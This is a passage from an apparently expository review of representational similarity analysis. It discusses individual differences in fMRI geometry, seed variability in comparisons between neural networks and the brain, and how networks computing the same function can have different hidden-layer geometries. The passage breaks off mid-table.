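Suppose that a measured response is the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part that is specific to one person but recurs whenever that person sees the stimulus, and noise that is new each time. If these parts are independent and have variances *s*, *i* and *n*, then

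within-person correlation = (*s* + *i*) / (*s* + *i* + *n*)

between-person correlation = *s* / (*s* + *i* + *n*)

With *s* = 0.1, *i* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.7, the same person's responses on two occasions correlate at 0.3, and two people's responses correlate at 0.1. Noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.1 and 1, so the between-person correlation alone overstates how much people differ. Dividing it by the within-person correlation cancels the noise and gives *s*/(*s* + *i*), the share of the repeatable variance that people have in common, which is one third here. If the two correlations were equal, there would be no evidence of individual differences, however low both were. The same reasoning applies to RDMs, with the list of distances in place of the list of responses.

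Within-person reliability also sets a noise ceiling, the highest score that could be expected given the noise. In the example, another person's scan of equal quality could be expected to correlate with this person's at no more than 0.3. A noiseless predictor, such as a perfect model of this person, could reach √0.3, or about 0.55. Researchers with only one scan per person often estimate a ceiling from the group instead, by correlating each person's RDM with the average of the others'. Individual differences lower this ceiling just as noise does, so a model can reach it by capturing only what people share.

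Feilong, Huckins and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Individual Differences in Brain Responses during Naturalistic Movie Viewing*, applied this division to 90 people who watched the same half hour of a film twice, about a year apart. Throughout the cortex, a person's responses correlated more strongly with their own responses a year later than with anyone else's. The shared part was larger than the individual part in visual and auditory cortex, but smaller over much of the rest of the cortex, especially in prefrontal regions.

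This is strong evidence that people's responses differ in lasting ways, but it does not isolate geometry. The study compared responses at single points on the cortex after aligning the brains only by anatomy, so, as Feilong and colleagues acknowledge, the individual part mixes differences in what the brain represents with differences in where it represents it. The noise term also includes more than noise, since someone who already knows the plot may respond differently the second time.

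### Reliable differences in fine detail

The 2018 study by Feilong and colleagues removed most differences in location before looking for differences between people. Twenty people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. The researchers used the first half of the film to work out how to rotate each person's responses into a common space built from 11 other people. They then split the second half into two parts. For each part and each small patch of cortex, they computed every person's RDM (in one part, 222,778 distances between 668 time points) and correlated the RDMs of all 190 pairs of people. This gave a table for each part showing how similar each pair was, and the correlation between the two tables measured the reliability of the individual differences.

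| Basis of comparison | Reliability after anatomical alignment | Reliability after hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry (RDMs) | 0.472 | 0.601 |
| Responses, average of each patch | 0.496 | 0.528 |
| Responses, fine pattern within each patch | 0.415 | 0.660 |

Hyperalignment made the differences between people more reliable, and for geometry it did so in 77.5% of patches. If people differed only in where their responses lie, hyperalignment should have left little more than noise, and reliability should have fallen sharply. The gain came almost entirely from the fine pattern, which anatomical alignment scrambles, rather than from the average response of each patch, which is fairly robust to misalignment.

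Feilong and colleagues explain why misalignment lowers reliability even though a person's anatomy is the same in both parts of the film. If one person's voxel prefers one kind of stimulus and the voxel at the same position in someone else prefers another, their apparent similarity depends on when the film shows each kind. The two people will look alike in a stretch where both kinds always appear together, and different in a stretch where they alternate.

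Reliability limits how well brain differences can predict anything else. The highest correlation we can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a behavioural test had a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with differences in geometry could reach about 0.69 after hyperalignment, compared with 0.61 before.

The figure of 0.601 doesn't measure how large the differences are. People could differ only very slightly, but in the same way in both parts of the film. Both parts also came from a single scanning session, so anything that stayed constant during it, such as one person's restlessness or drowsiness, would count as a reliable difference. Evidence from separate days, or from behaviour, is less likely to have this problem.

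### Differences that match a person's own judgements

In *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014) showed people photographs of unfamiliar objects and of objects with personal meaning, such as their own car or bicycle, and scanned each person on two days. Each person's geometry was stable across the two days and distinct from other people's, both in early visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex. The geometry in inferior temporal cortex also predicted the participants' judgements of how dissimilar the objects were.

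To find out whether it predicted what was unique to each person, Charest and colleagues used an individuation index:

index = (correlation of a person's brain RDM with that person's own judgements) − (its average correlation with other people's judgements)

Random noise lowers both terms, so it cannot make the index reliably positive. A geometry that everyone shares cannot do so either, because it would predict a stranger's judgements equally well. In inferior temporal cortex, the index was positive for the personally meaningful objects but not for the unfamiliar ones. This shows that some individual geometry matters for perception, but not how much of it does.

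Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, looked for the same effect in objects without personal meaning. They used 40 photographs, four from each of ten categories. Outside the scanner, 23 people arranged the photographs within each category on a screen, placing objects that looked more alike closer together. One person's distances correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.69, with individual values between 0.54 and 0.81. Agreement was lower for the most similar objects (0.64) than for the least similar (0.72). A separate group who repeated the task gave stable arrangements, so carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement.

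In the scanner, the same people had to notice when an object, or only its category, appeared twice in a row. They more often confused objects they had judged similar, and their own judgements predicted these errors better than other people's did. Four regions had geometries that correlated with a person's own judgements, but only perirhinal cortex and anterolateral entorhinal cortex had a positive individuation index. These neighbouring regions in the medial temporal lobe receive highly processed visual information. Their index was also significantly higher than that of the other regions and remained positive when Ferko and colleagues kept only the most similar objects. Early visual cortex and lateral occipital cortex, which lie earlier in the visual pathway, followed the group's average judgements instead, but only for objects that were fairly easy to tell apart.

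The two studies' results are compatible, although they seem to place the individual component in different regions. Lateral occipital cortex is often counted as part of inferior temporal cortex, and neither study found an individual component there for unfamiliar objects. Ferko and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the two medial temporal regions and the group's average judgements, but this result is harder to accept at face value. A typical person's judgements correlate at 0.69 with everyone else's, so a region that follows a person's own judgements should also follow the average to some extent. With 23 people, such a correlation could easily have gone undetected.

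Averaging judgements across people can completely hide a match between brain activity and individual judgements. Levine and Schwarzbach (2021), in *Individualizing Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe an experiment on emotion in which Levine and colleagues compared brain RDMs with each person's own judgements and with the group average. The individual judgements matched activity in the insula but not in ventral temporal cortex, while the average judgements matched activity in ventral temporal cortex but not in the insula.

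Levine and Schwarzbach also warn that similarity judgements change with the task. People asked to arrange pictures by colour produce a different geometry from people asked to arrange them by function. When participants simply look at pictures, each may attend to different features, and their RDMs may differ for that reason alone. These are real differences in what people are doing with the pictures, comparable to the different strategies that animals sometimes adopt for the same task.

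People have even more freedom when they imagine an experience. Anderson, McDermott and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding individual identity from brain activity elicited in imagining common experiences*, asked 26 people, with an average age of 73, to imagine themselves in 20 common scenarios such as a wedding or a restaurant. The researchers used each person's verbal descriptions and ratings of the imagined experiences to build a table of how similar the scenarios were for that person. A person's own table predicted their brain geometry better than other people's tables did. But the participants imagined different things when they read "a wedding", so the result is not evidence that brains represent the same content differently.

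### Geometry shared across eight people

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2026) takes the opposite approach and maps where people's geometries agree. The researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. They divided each hemisphere into 180 regions, computed an RDM for each region and person, and correlated the RDMs across people.

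Agreement was highest in early visual cortex. It was also high in two other clusters of regions, one on the underside of the brain that responds to the layout of scenes and one on the side that responds to bodies and movement. Agreement was much lower in prefrontal regions, though still above chance. This resembles the decline in consistency with depth in image networks, but in the brain the reliability of the signal also varies between regions. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found more agreement where responses were more stable. They judged that stability was necessary for detecting agreement but did not fully explain where agreement was high.

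In a region with reliable signals, between-person correlations can be high and within-person correlations even higher. High agreement between people in early visual cortex is therefore consistent with Charest and colleagues' finding that geometry there was unique to each person.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla then identified and removed the single dimension that contributed most to the shared geometry of each cluster. Agreement fell by 30.4% in the lateral cluster, 8.0% in early visual cortex and 3.7% in the scene cluster. In the lateral cluster, this dimension separated photographs that contained people or animals, about 65% of the set, from those that did not. When the researchers used only photographs without people or animals, agreement in this cluster dropped sharply. Much of the geometry that people share there therefore reflects one coarse distinction. Similarly, the image networks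 matched more closely in how they arranged classes than in how they arranged single images.

The amount of agreement also depends on the experiment. In a second dataset, four people saw similar photographs for one second instead of three, in a scanner with a weaker magnetic field. The scene and lateral clusters were still visible, but early visual cortex no longer stood out, probably because its signals were less reliable. In a third dataset, three people saw isolated objects for half a second each, and neither the scene nor the lateral cluster was prominent. An estimate of how much geometry people share in a region is therefore specific to the stimuli, task and scanner used.

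### What fMRI cannot resolve

The film studies by Van Uden and colleagues and by Feilong and colleagues (2018) used voxels 3 mm wide and took one image every 2.5 seconds. Single neurons, and the small columns of similarly tuned neurons that make up much of the cortex, are far smaller than this, and neural activity changes far faster. Such coarse measurement loses detail and can also create differences in geometry that the neurons themselves don't have.

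Two people with identical neural geometry could have different geometry when measured in voxels, because of how their cortex lies relative to the scanner's grid or because their blood vessels drain the tissue differently. For example, if one cluster of neurons responds only to cats and another only to dogs, a voxel containing both clusters responds equally to cats and dogs, and the distance between the two patterns is 0. If the border between two voxels runs between the clusters, the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance is 1.41. Two people with different neural geometry could also look the same if voxels average away the difference.

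Reliability only partly protects against such artefacts. When a person is scanned again on another day, the voxel grid shifts, but the blood vessels and the layout of neuron clusters stay the same. A geometry can therefore be stable across days and unique to a person even if their neural code is no different from anyone else's. Stable habits of looking could have the same effect in the film studies, where people moved their eyes freely. Agreement with behaviour is more convincing, because there is no reason to expect an accident of voxels or blood vessels to match the way that person judges similarity. The findings of Charest and colleagues and of Ferko and colleagues are therefore better evidence of individual differences in neural geometry than reliability figures, even though they cover fewer regions.

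## Does the choice of seed change which model looks most like the brain?

Neuroscientists often compare several trained networks with brain recordings and treat the one that scores highest as the best model of a brain region. They usually test one trained instance of each network. Mehrer and colleagues warned that a single instance may match the brain well or badly by chance, and advised researchers to draw conclusions from groups of instances. How often the seed changes the ranking depends on how much the brain scores vary between seeds, which several studies measured in 2026.

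### Five seeds against human fMRI

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with four learning rules: backpropagation, the standard method, and three alternatives that might be more plausible in a brain. A fifth condition left the network untrained, and each condition had five seeds. The score was the rank correlation between a network's RDM and a person's, averaged over three people who had viewed 720 photographs of objects in a scanner.

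In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained networks scored 0.053 and the backpropagation networks 0.022. Both scores were low, but so was the noise ceiling, whose lower estimate was 0.051. Scores in V1 and the neighbouring area V2 had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.001 to 0.006, so a different seed would almost never have reversed the 0.031 difference.

In inferior temporal cortex, backpropagation led by 0.005. Scores varied even less across seeds there (0.0005 to 0.002), and the worst backpropagation seed outscored the best untrained one. But when Leutenegger resampled the photographs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.004 to 0.014, so a different set of photographs could have reversed the order for all the seeds.

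A small calculation shows when a few seeds are enough. If *s* is the standard error due to the choice of stimuli, *σ* the standard deviation across seeds and *n* the number of seeds per condition, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(*s*² + 2*σ*²/*n*)

A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so *s* is about 0.0061 in V1 and 0.0046 in inferior temporal cortex. With the largest reported values of *σ* (0.006 and 0.002), the difference divided by its standard error is:

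| Seeds per condition | V1 | Inferior temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for a reliable difference. One seed would have been enough to reach it in V1. In inferior temporal cortex, even a hundred seeds would have been too few, and the study needed more photographs or better brain data. The formula also leaves out variation between people, and three participants are too few to estimate that precisely.

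### When all the seeds share an artefact

The V1 result was stable across seeds but depended on how the data were prepared. Leutenegger (2026) reanalysed networks of the same design in a follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*. The untrained networks led the trained ones by 0.030 in the original analysis but trailed by 0.011 after each unit's responses were standardised. When a linear readout predicted the voxels directly, the trained network did better for all five seeds.

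The untrained network's advantage came from a pattern of voxel responses common to all the photographs, which the original analysis had left in the data. With correlation distance, this pattern made both the brain's and the networks' RDMs depend mostly on how strongly each photograph drove the response. Leutenegger predicted that leaving such a pattern in the Natural Scenes Dataset would create the same advantage there. The advantage appeared for all eight people, but it appeared in none of 28 analyses that used the dataset's standard normalisation. Averaging over seeds can't remove this kind of error, because it affects every seed in the same direction.

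### Cases where the seed mattered

The artificial-language study by Yang and colleagues shows that a stable geometry doesn't guarantee a stable match to the brain. They compared their small transformers with fMRI scans of 102 adults who were learning the same language. At each brain location, they measured how well a model's RDM explained the local neural RDM after accounting for other models, sentence length and the timing of the experiment. They used these measurements to map where the model matched the brain, with a separate map for each of the ten instances per objective.

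| Training objective | Correlation between maps from different seeds (two layers) | Instances with a significant match |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.87 and 0.86 | 10 of 10 |
| Judging grammar, from correct answers | 0.11 and 0.13 | 4 of 10 |
| Judging grammar, from rewards | not given | 0 of 10 |

The models that learned grammar from correct answers had slightly more consistent RDMs across seeds than the prediction models, but their maps were very inconsistent. This may be because much of the geometry their seeds share reflects things the analysis removes, such as sentence length, so what remains is mostly specific to each seed.

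The main analysis used a single instance of each model and found that, in the grammar model trained on correct answers, the second layer matched the brain more strongly than the first. When Yang and colleagues averaged the RDMs of ten instances, only the first layer matched significantly. Mehrer and colleagues warned about this kind of accident. But the finding that prediction models match the brain more broadly held up across seeds.

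Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, checked the effect of the seed in untrained image networks. From repeated scans in the Natural Scenes Dataset, they identified the patterns of response in each visual region that recurred reliably. They then measured how far the responses predicted from a network covered those patterns, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Architecture | Trained (one copy) | Untrained, mean of four seeds | Untrained, range |
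|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0.551–0.672 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.496–0.636 |
| VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.498–0.626 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 0.770 | 0.513 | 0.507–0.519 |

Every trained network scored above all four untrained versions of itself, so training helped whichever seed was used, though the estimated size of the benefit varied with the seed. Some of the study's comparisons used only one untrained seed, which happened to be the lowest-scoring of the four for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. With that seed, the average benefit of training was 0.214, compared with 0.177 over all four. For ResNet-18 alone, it was 0.176 instead of 0.104. The score ranges of the three untrained convolutional networks also overlap, so which untrained architecture looks most like the brain can depend on the seed.

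We don't know whether the choice of seed can also decide which trained architecture looks most like the brain, because Nakamura and colleagues tested one copy of each. The trained scores differ by at most 0.056, about one standard deviation of the untrained convolutional networks' scores. If we ignore uncertainty from stimuli and people, a difference *δ* is twice its standard error when each model has about 8(*σ*/*δ*)² seeds, where *σ* is the standard deviation across seeds. If trained copies varied as much as untrained ones, with *σ* around 0.06, separating ResNet-50 from VGG-16 would take about nine copies of each. Separating ResNet-18 from VGG-16, which are 0.007 apart, would take more than 500. Trained copies may well vary less than this, as they did in Leutenegger's small networks, but we can't measure that variation from one copy of each architecture.

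### How much evidence ten instances provide

Ten instances form 45 pairs, but the 45 correlations are not independent observations. Each instance belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual training run affects a fifth of the data. Suppose nine instances correlate with one another at 0.9 and the tenth correlates with each of them at only 0.4. The mean is 0.8, and its standard error would be about 0.03 if the 45 values were independent.

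A better estimate leaves out one instance at a time. Without the unusual instance, the mean rises to 0.9, and without any other instance it falls to 0.789. The standard error is the square root of 9/10 times the summed squared deviations of these ten means from their average:

√(0.9 × (0.1² + 9 × 0.011²)) = 0.10

This is more than three times the naive figure. Yang and colleagues used this approach for their brain maps. The mean correlation between seeds for the first layer of the grammar model trained on correct answers was 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.224, so this weak agreement is barely distinguishable from none.

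Few instances also limit what a significance test can show. In his follow-up, Leutenegger compared trained and untrained networks seed by seed. If there were no real difference, each seed's result would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all five would go in the predicted direction with probability 1/32, or 0.031. A two-sided version of this test doubles that to 0.0625, so it needs at least six seeds to reach the conventional 0.05 level, however large the difference.

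A study samples people and experimental conditions as well as seeds. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) presents methods that guard against overfitting to the particular people tested and to the experimental conditions, such as the stimuli. By the same reasoning, a claim about an architecture or a training objective must also generalise over seeds. A study could resample people, stimuli and seeds together and check how often the same model wins. If the claim is only that one published set of weights predicts a brain region well, it doesn't need to generalise over seeds.

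### What seeds have in common with the brain

If a score depends mainly on what all seeds learn, it can be stable across seeds even when much of the geometry is not. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this with 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in seed. They split each layer's activity into principal components, 36,596 in total, and gave each component two scores. Universality was the median accuracy of linear regressions that predicted the component from the other networks' activity. Brain similarity was the average accuracy of the same kind of regression from eight people's fMRI responses to 872 photographs.

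Most components scored near zero on universality, meaning they were specific to one network. The few that recurred in every network were also the most similar to the brain, and across all components, universality and brain similarity had a rank correlation of 0.61. Part of this correlation arises because components that carry more variance tend to score higher on both measures. After Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlation fell to 0.29. The pattern was similar for networks that differed in architecture or training task.

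They then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA comparison with visual cortex. The scores didn't fall, and for trained networks they rose slightly. This helps explain how two seeds can have quite different RDMs and still score about the same against the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) similarly found that, across different models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex (*r* = 0.74) and human judgements (*r* = 0.76).

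These results support treating many seed-specific dimensions as noise when the aim is to predict what people's visual responses have in common. They don't show that these dimensions are useless to the network, or that no brain has anything like them, because brain similarity was averaged over eight people and a dimension that matched only one of them would score low. A dimension that many networks share also isn't necessarily brain-like. Untrained networks share dimensions too, but these resembled the brain much less, and Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension of little use for anything else.

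### Would the right model win?

We don't know which model of a real brain is correct, so we can't check whether a comparison has picked the right one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers and compared them with six candidate networks, including one of the same architecture. This matching candidate had a different seed from the target for five of the six architectures and was an exact copy of the target for the sixth.

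Linear regression identified the right architecture for most layers but the wrong one for several. For example, some layers of ResNet18 were more similar to CORnet-S than to another ResNet18. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and ResNet18 has none, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent. CKA always gave the matching architecture the highest score, though sometimes narrowly, and the margin grew when Han and colleagues included all the target's units. Both methods worked better with objects and natural photographs than with textures and noise.

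For regression, then, changing the seed can lower the score as much as changing the architecture. Averaging over more instances would make each architecture's score more precise, but it wouldn't necessarily rank the right one first, since another architecture might predict the target better on average. The same problem affected comparisons between types of architecture. When Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's own architecture, the two groups' scores overlapped for many layers.

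They also found that AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because recorded neurons and network units differ in number and noise. Even so, if a second copy of the correct model would score no higher than existing models do, researchers can't identify the correct model by looking for a higher regression score.

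## Can the same function be computed with different geometries?

A second copy of the right model can match a network poorly because a network's function doesn't determine its geometry. The simplest demonstration is a two-layer linear network, which turns an input *x* into the output

*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

A linear network with one hidden layer maps an input *x* to a hidden representation *W*₁*x*, and then to an output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. As in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves every output unchanged. But it changes the relative distances between stimuli in the hidden layer, unless *Q* only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the representation.

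Networks A and C, the three-stimulus example used to compare similarity measures, differ in just this way. Suppose that the inputs are the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that both of A's layers pass them on unchanged. C's first layer triples the first number, and its readout, diag(1/3, 1), divides it by three again:

| Input | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of C | Output of A | Output of C |
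|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The outputs agree on these inputs and on all others, although the RDMs of the hidden layers correlate at only about 0.56.

Networks can also have the same geometry but compute different functions. For example, a readout that adds A's two hidden units outputs 1, 1 and 2 for the three stimuli, while a readout that subtracts the second unit from the first outputs 1, −1 and 0. In *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?* (2026), a conference keynote and tutorial, Grant, Braun and colleagues use the term "double dissociation" for the full pattern, in which networks with the same function can have the same or different geometries, and so can networks with different functions.

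### The solution manifold

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a task leaves a two-layer linear network. They derived formulas for the whole solution manifold, the set of all weight settings that reach the lowest possible training error. The formulas hold for any data and any learning procedure, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

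One of their illustrations is a network with only three weights. Weights *a* and *b* connect two inputs to one hidden unit, and *c* connects that unit to the output. The only training example is the input (2, 0) with the target 2. The output is 2*ac*, so the network is correct whenever *ac* = 1. Since the second input is always 0 in training, *b* can have any value. The solutions therefore form a surface, on which we can choose any *b* and any nonzero *a*, and *a* determines *c*.

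Braun and colleagues divide the manifold into four families, according to what else a solution minimises. In this table, *X* has one column per training input:

| Family | Quantity minimised besides training error | Solutions in the example | Hidden response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | *ac* = 1, any *b* | Any number except 0 |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖² | *ac* = 1, *b* = 0 | Any number except 0 |
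| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activity plus readout weights, ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | *a* = 0.71, *c* = 1.41, any *b* | 1.41 |
| Minimum weight norm | All weights, ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | *a* = 1, *c* = 1, *b* = 0 | 2 |

In the last two rows, *a* and *c* could also both be negative, which would reverse the sign of the hidden response.

The first two families allow almost any geometry because they restrict only what the two layers do together. The first layer can stretch a direction by any amount if the readout shrinks it back. It can also respond to input features that are irrelevant to the task if the hidden layer has enough spare dimensions for the readout to cancel them.

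The last two families remove this freedom by penalizing the size of both layers. Suppose the overall map has to multiply some direction by *s*. If the first layer multiplies it by *p*, the readout must multiply it by *s*/*p*. The sum of squares, *p*² + *s*²/*p*², is smallest when *p*² = *s*, so each layer multiplies by √*s*. This fixes how far the hidden layer stretches every relevant direction, and responses to irrelevant features disappear because they would only add to the sum. We can still rotate or reflect the hidden layer, but this changes neither the sum of squares nor any distances.

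The two minimum-norm families usually have different geometries. For minimum weight norm, the geometry depends on both the inputs and the targets. For minimum representation norm with linearly independent inputs, it depends only on the targets. If *Y* has one column of targets per stimulus, the table of dot products between hidden patterns, which determines all the distances, is

(*Y*ᵀ*Y*)^½

The two geometries coincide when the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable. But a fixed geometry doesn't fully identify the function. Rotating the targets, or just swapping two output units, changes the function but leaves *Y*ᵀ*Y*, and therefore the hidden geometry, the same.

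Braun and colleagues call a geometry task-specific if the training data fully determine it, and task-agnostic if it depends on the particular weights. They demonstrated the difference with a task about 16 items in a hierarchy. Each input was a random vector, and the target listed the item's place in the hierarchy (a pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). In one perfect least-squares solution, the table of hidden activity forms a picture of an elephant, and the similarities between items are highly structured but unrelated to the hierarchy. In a minimum-representation-norm solution, the hidden activity looks random, yet items close in the hierarchy have similar patterns.

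### What favours a task-specific geometry

If a task allows almost any geometry, the task alone can't explain the geometries that researchers find in brains and networks. Braun and colleagues tested three possible practical advantages of these geometries, and only one of them selects a task-specific geometry.

Selecting the solutions that generalise best to a second set of data does not rule out task-agnostic ones, because the outputs for new inputs depend only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. Selecting for robustness to input noise doesn't rule them out either, because the noise passes through the same product and the average error is lowest for the whole least-squares family. A and C generalise equally well, and noisy inputs harm them equally.

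Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight has a larger effect when the hidden unit it multiplies is more active, and an error in a first-layer weight has a larger effect when the readout weights are larger. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error grows with

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²

The minimum-representation-norm family minimises this quantity, so only that family is optimal. For the three stimuli above, the quantity is 4 + 2 = 6 for A and 20 + 1.1 = 21.1 for C, and the lowest possible value is about 5.5. C computes the same function as A but is much more vulnerable to faulty weights.

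Synapses fluctuate, so a brain may need this kind of robustness. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness could explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations. Their analysis shows that pressure for robust weights would be enough to produce a task-specific geometry in these simple networks. It is not evidence that brains have been under such pressure, and it does not rule out other causes.

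As Kornblith and colleagues pointed out, stretching a representation also affects what a network learns from it. Suppose we attach a new readout with zero weights to A and to C and take one small gradient descent step on another task. C's first unit then has nine times as large an effect on the output as A's, because its activity and the change in its weight are both three times as large. Grant and colleagues use the term representational plurality for geometries that support identical behaviour but differ in what a system can do with them next, such as transferring to a new task or memorising. They propose withholding part of the training data and then testing behaviour, which can reveal some of these differences. Detecting differences that leave the outputs unchanged for all possible inputs requires further learning or disturbing the network.

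### What regression and RSA detect

Braun and colleagues took random walks on the solution manifold to see how this freedom affects similarity scores. For the least-squares family, they repeatedly changed the weights at random and then restored the network to a perfect solution. For the two minimum-norm families, they randomly rotated the hidden layer. They compared networks that computed the same function and networks that computed different ones.

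Linear regression scores depended mainly on which family each network came from, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Least-squares networks predicted other networks well even when the functions differed. Minimum-norm networks predicted least-squares networks poorly even when the functions were the same. Researchers therefore can't reliably use these scores to tell whether two networks compute the same function.

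When at least one of the two networks was a least-squares network, the RSA score rose and fell unpredictably during the walks. When both came from the same minimum-norm family and computed the same function, their RDMs matched perfectly throughout. When one was a minimum-weight-norm network and the other a minimum-representation-norm network, the score stayed constant but below 1, even though both computed the same function. RSA is therefore a reliable guide to function only if both networks are known to have the same kind of task-specific geometry, which is hard to establish for a brain.

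These effects are large partly because the task is small. The networks had 16 hidden units and only four training stimuli, which give an RDM just six distances, so large fluctuations are unsurprising. The least-squares networks could predict almost anything because they had more units than stimuli, while the minimum-norm networks could not because the task's two outputs limited their activity to two dimensions. The same problems can arise with more stimuli, but we can't tell from these simulations how severe they would be.

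### Networks with nonlinear units

No one has a full description of the solution manifold for nonlinear networks in general, even with two layers. But researchers know many changes to the weights that preserve a network's function. Most artificial networks use units of a type called ReLU, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. For these units, Braun and colleagues used the following:

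| Change | Why the outputs stay the same | Effect on hidden distances |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Their outgoing connections move with them | None |
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | The two changes cancel | Stretches or shrinks one axis |
| Add a unit with outgoing weights of zero | Later layers never receive its activity | Adds an arbitrary axis |
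| Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | The two halves add up | Stretches one axis by √2 |
| Change how the first layer responds to input patterns that never occur in the data | The change has no effect on the data | None for those data |

The second change is the nonlinear counterpart of turning A into C. ReLU networks don't allow every invertible *Q*, because if a unit mixes positive and negative contributions, the network can't separate them again after ReLU sets the unit's negative values to 0.

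Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. They then changed its weights so that the activity of these units for 1,024 training images, displayed as a square table, formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept the label the network had given it before. This constraint was looser than in the linear examples, because the label probabilities could change, as could the labels of new images. In a separate test, they used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, and these could also produce a task-agnostic geometry.

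The results on noise also carried over. Braun and colleagues took eight trained networks and made versions of them with rescaled, extra or duplicated units. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error. When they added noise to the weights, the modified versions deteriorated faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Input noise made a difference only for networks whose responses to unused input patterns had been altered.

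### When the outputs are exactly equal

Classifiers and language models produce probabilities, and these can constrain the last hidden layer more than a single label does. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that give label *y* the probability

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

Here *f*(*x*) is the last hidden representation of the input, *g*(*y*) is the vector of readout weights for the label, and the sum runs over all labels. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's *f* into the other's. Results that establish how far a model's outputs determine its internal quantities are called identifiability results.

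The proof is short. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels. The sums cancel, leaving

(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂))·*f*(*x*)

which must be the same in both models. If the representation has *M* dimensions, then *M* suitable pairs of labels give *M* linear equations, and solving them expresses one model's *f*(*x*) as a linear function of the other's. This works only if the *M* difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, a requirement known as the diversity condition. It takes at least *M* + 1 labels. GPT-2, an early language model, had about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions at most, so it could meet the condition. A ten-class image classifier can't if its last hidden layer has more than nine units.

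The linear example is consistent with this theorem. A and C have the same outputs, and an invertible linear map relates their hidden layers, so CCA scores them as identical while RSA does not. "Identifiable" here therefore allows the distances to differ. The theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may be less constrained.

Trained models only approximate the theorem's conditions, but Roeder and colleagues found the expected trends. For pairs of networks that learned to match patches of CIFAR-10 photographs, linear similarity rose with more training, more data and wider layers. Among four GPT-2 models of different sizes, the last layers were more linearly similar than earlier ones.

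### When the outputs are nearly equal

Two training runs almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations depends on how we measure closeness. Two models can be as close as we like in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which standard training in effect minimises, and still have representations that no linear map relates.

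The construction starts with a model whose classes form clusters around the origin, each near the readout vector for its label. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. For example, trucks might lie between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. If we lengthen the readout vectors in both, each model gives more probability to its top label, which is the same in both models. The models still differ in which wrong label is the next most likely, but both give the wrong labels so little probability that the KL divergence between the models approaches 0.

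Suppose that two models see a picture of a truck and assign these probabilities:

| | Truck | Ship | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
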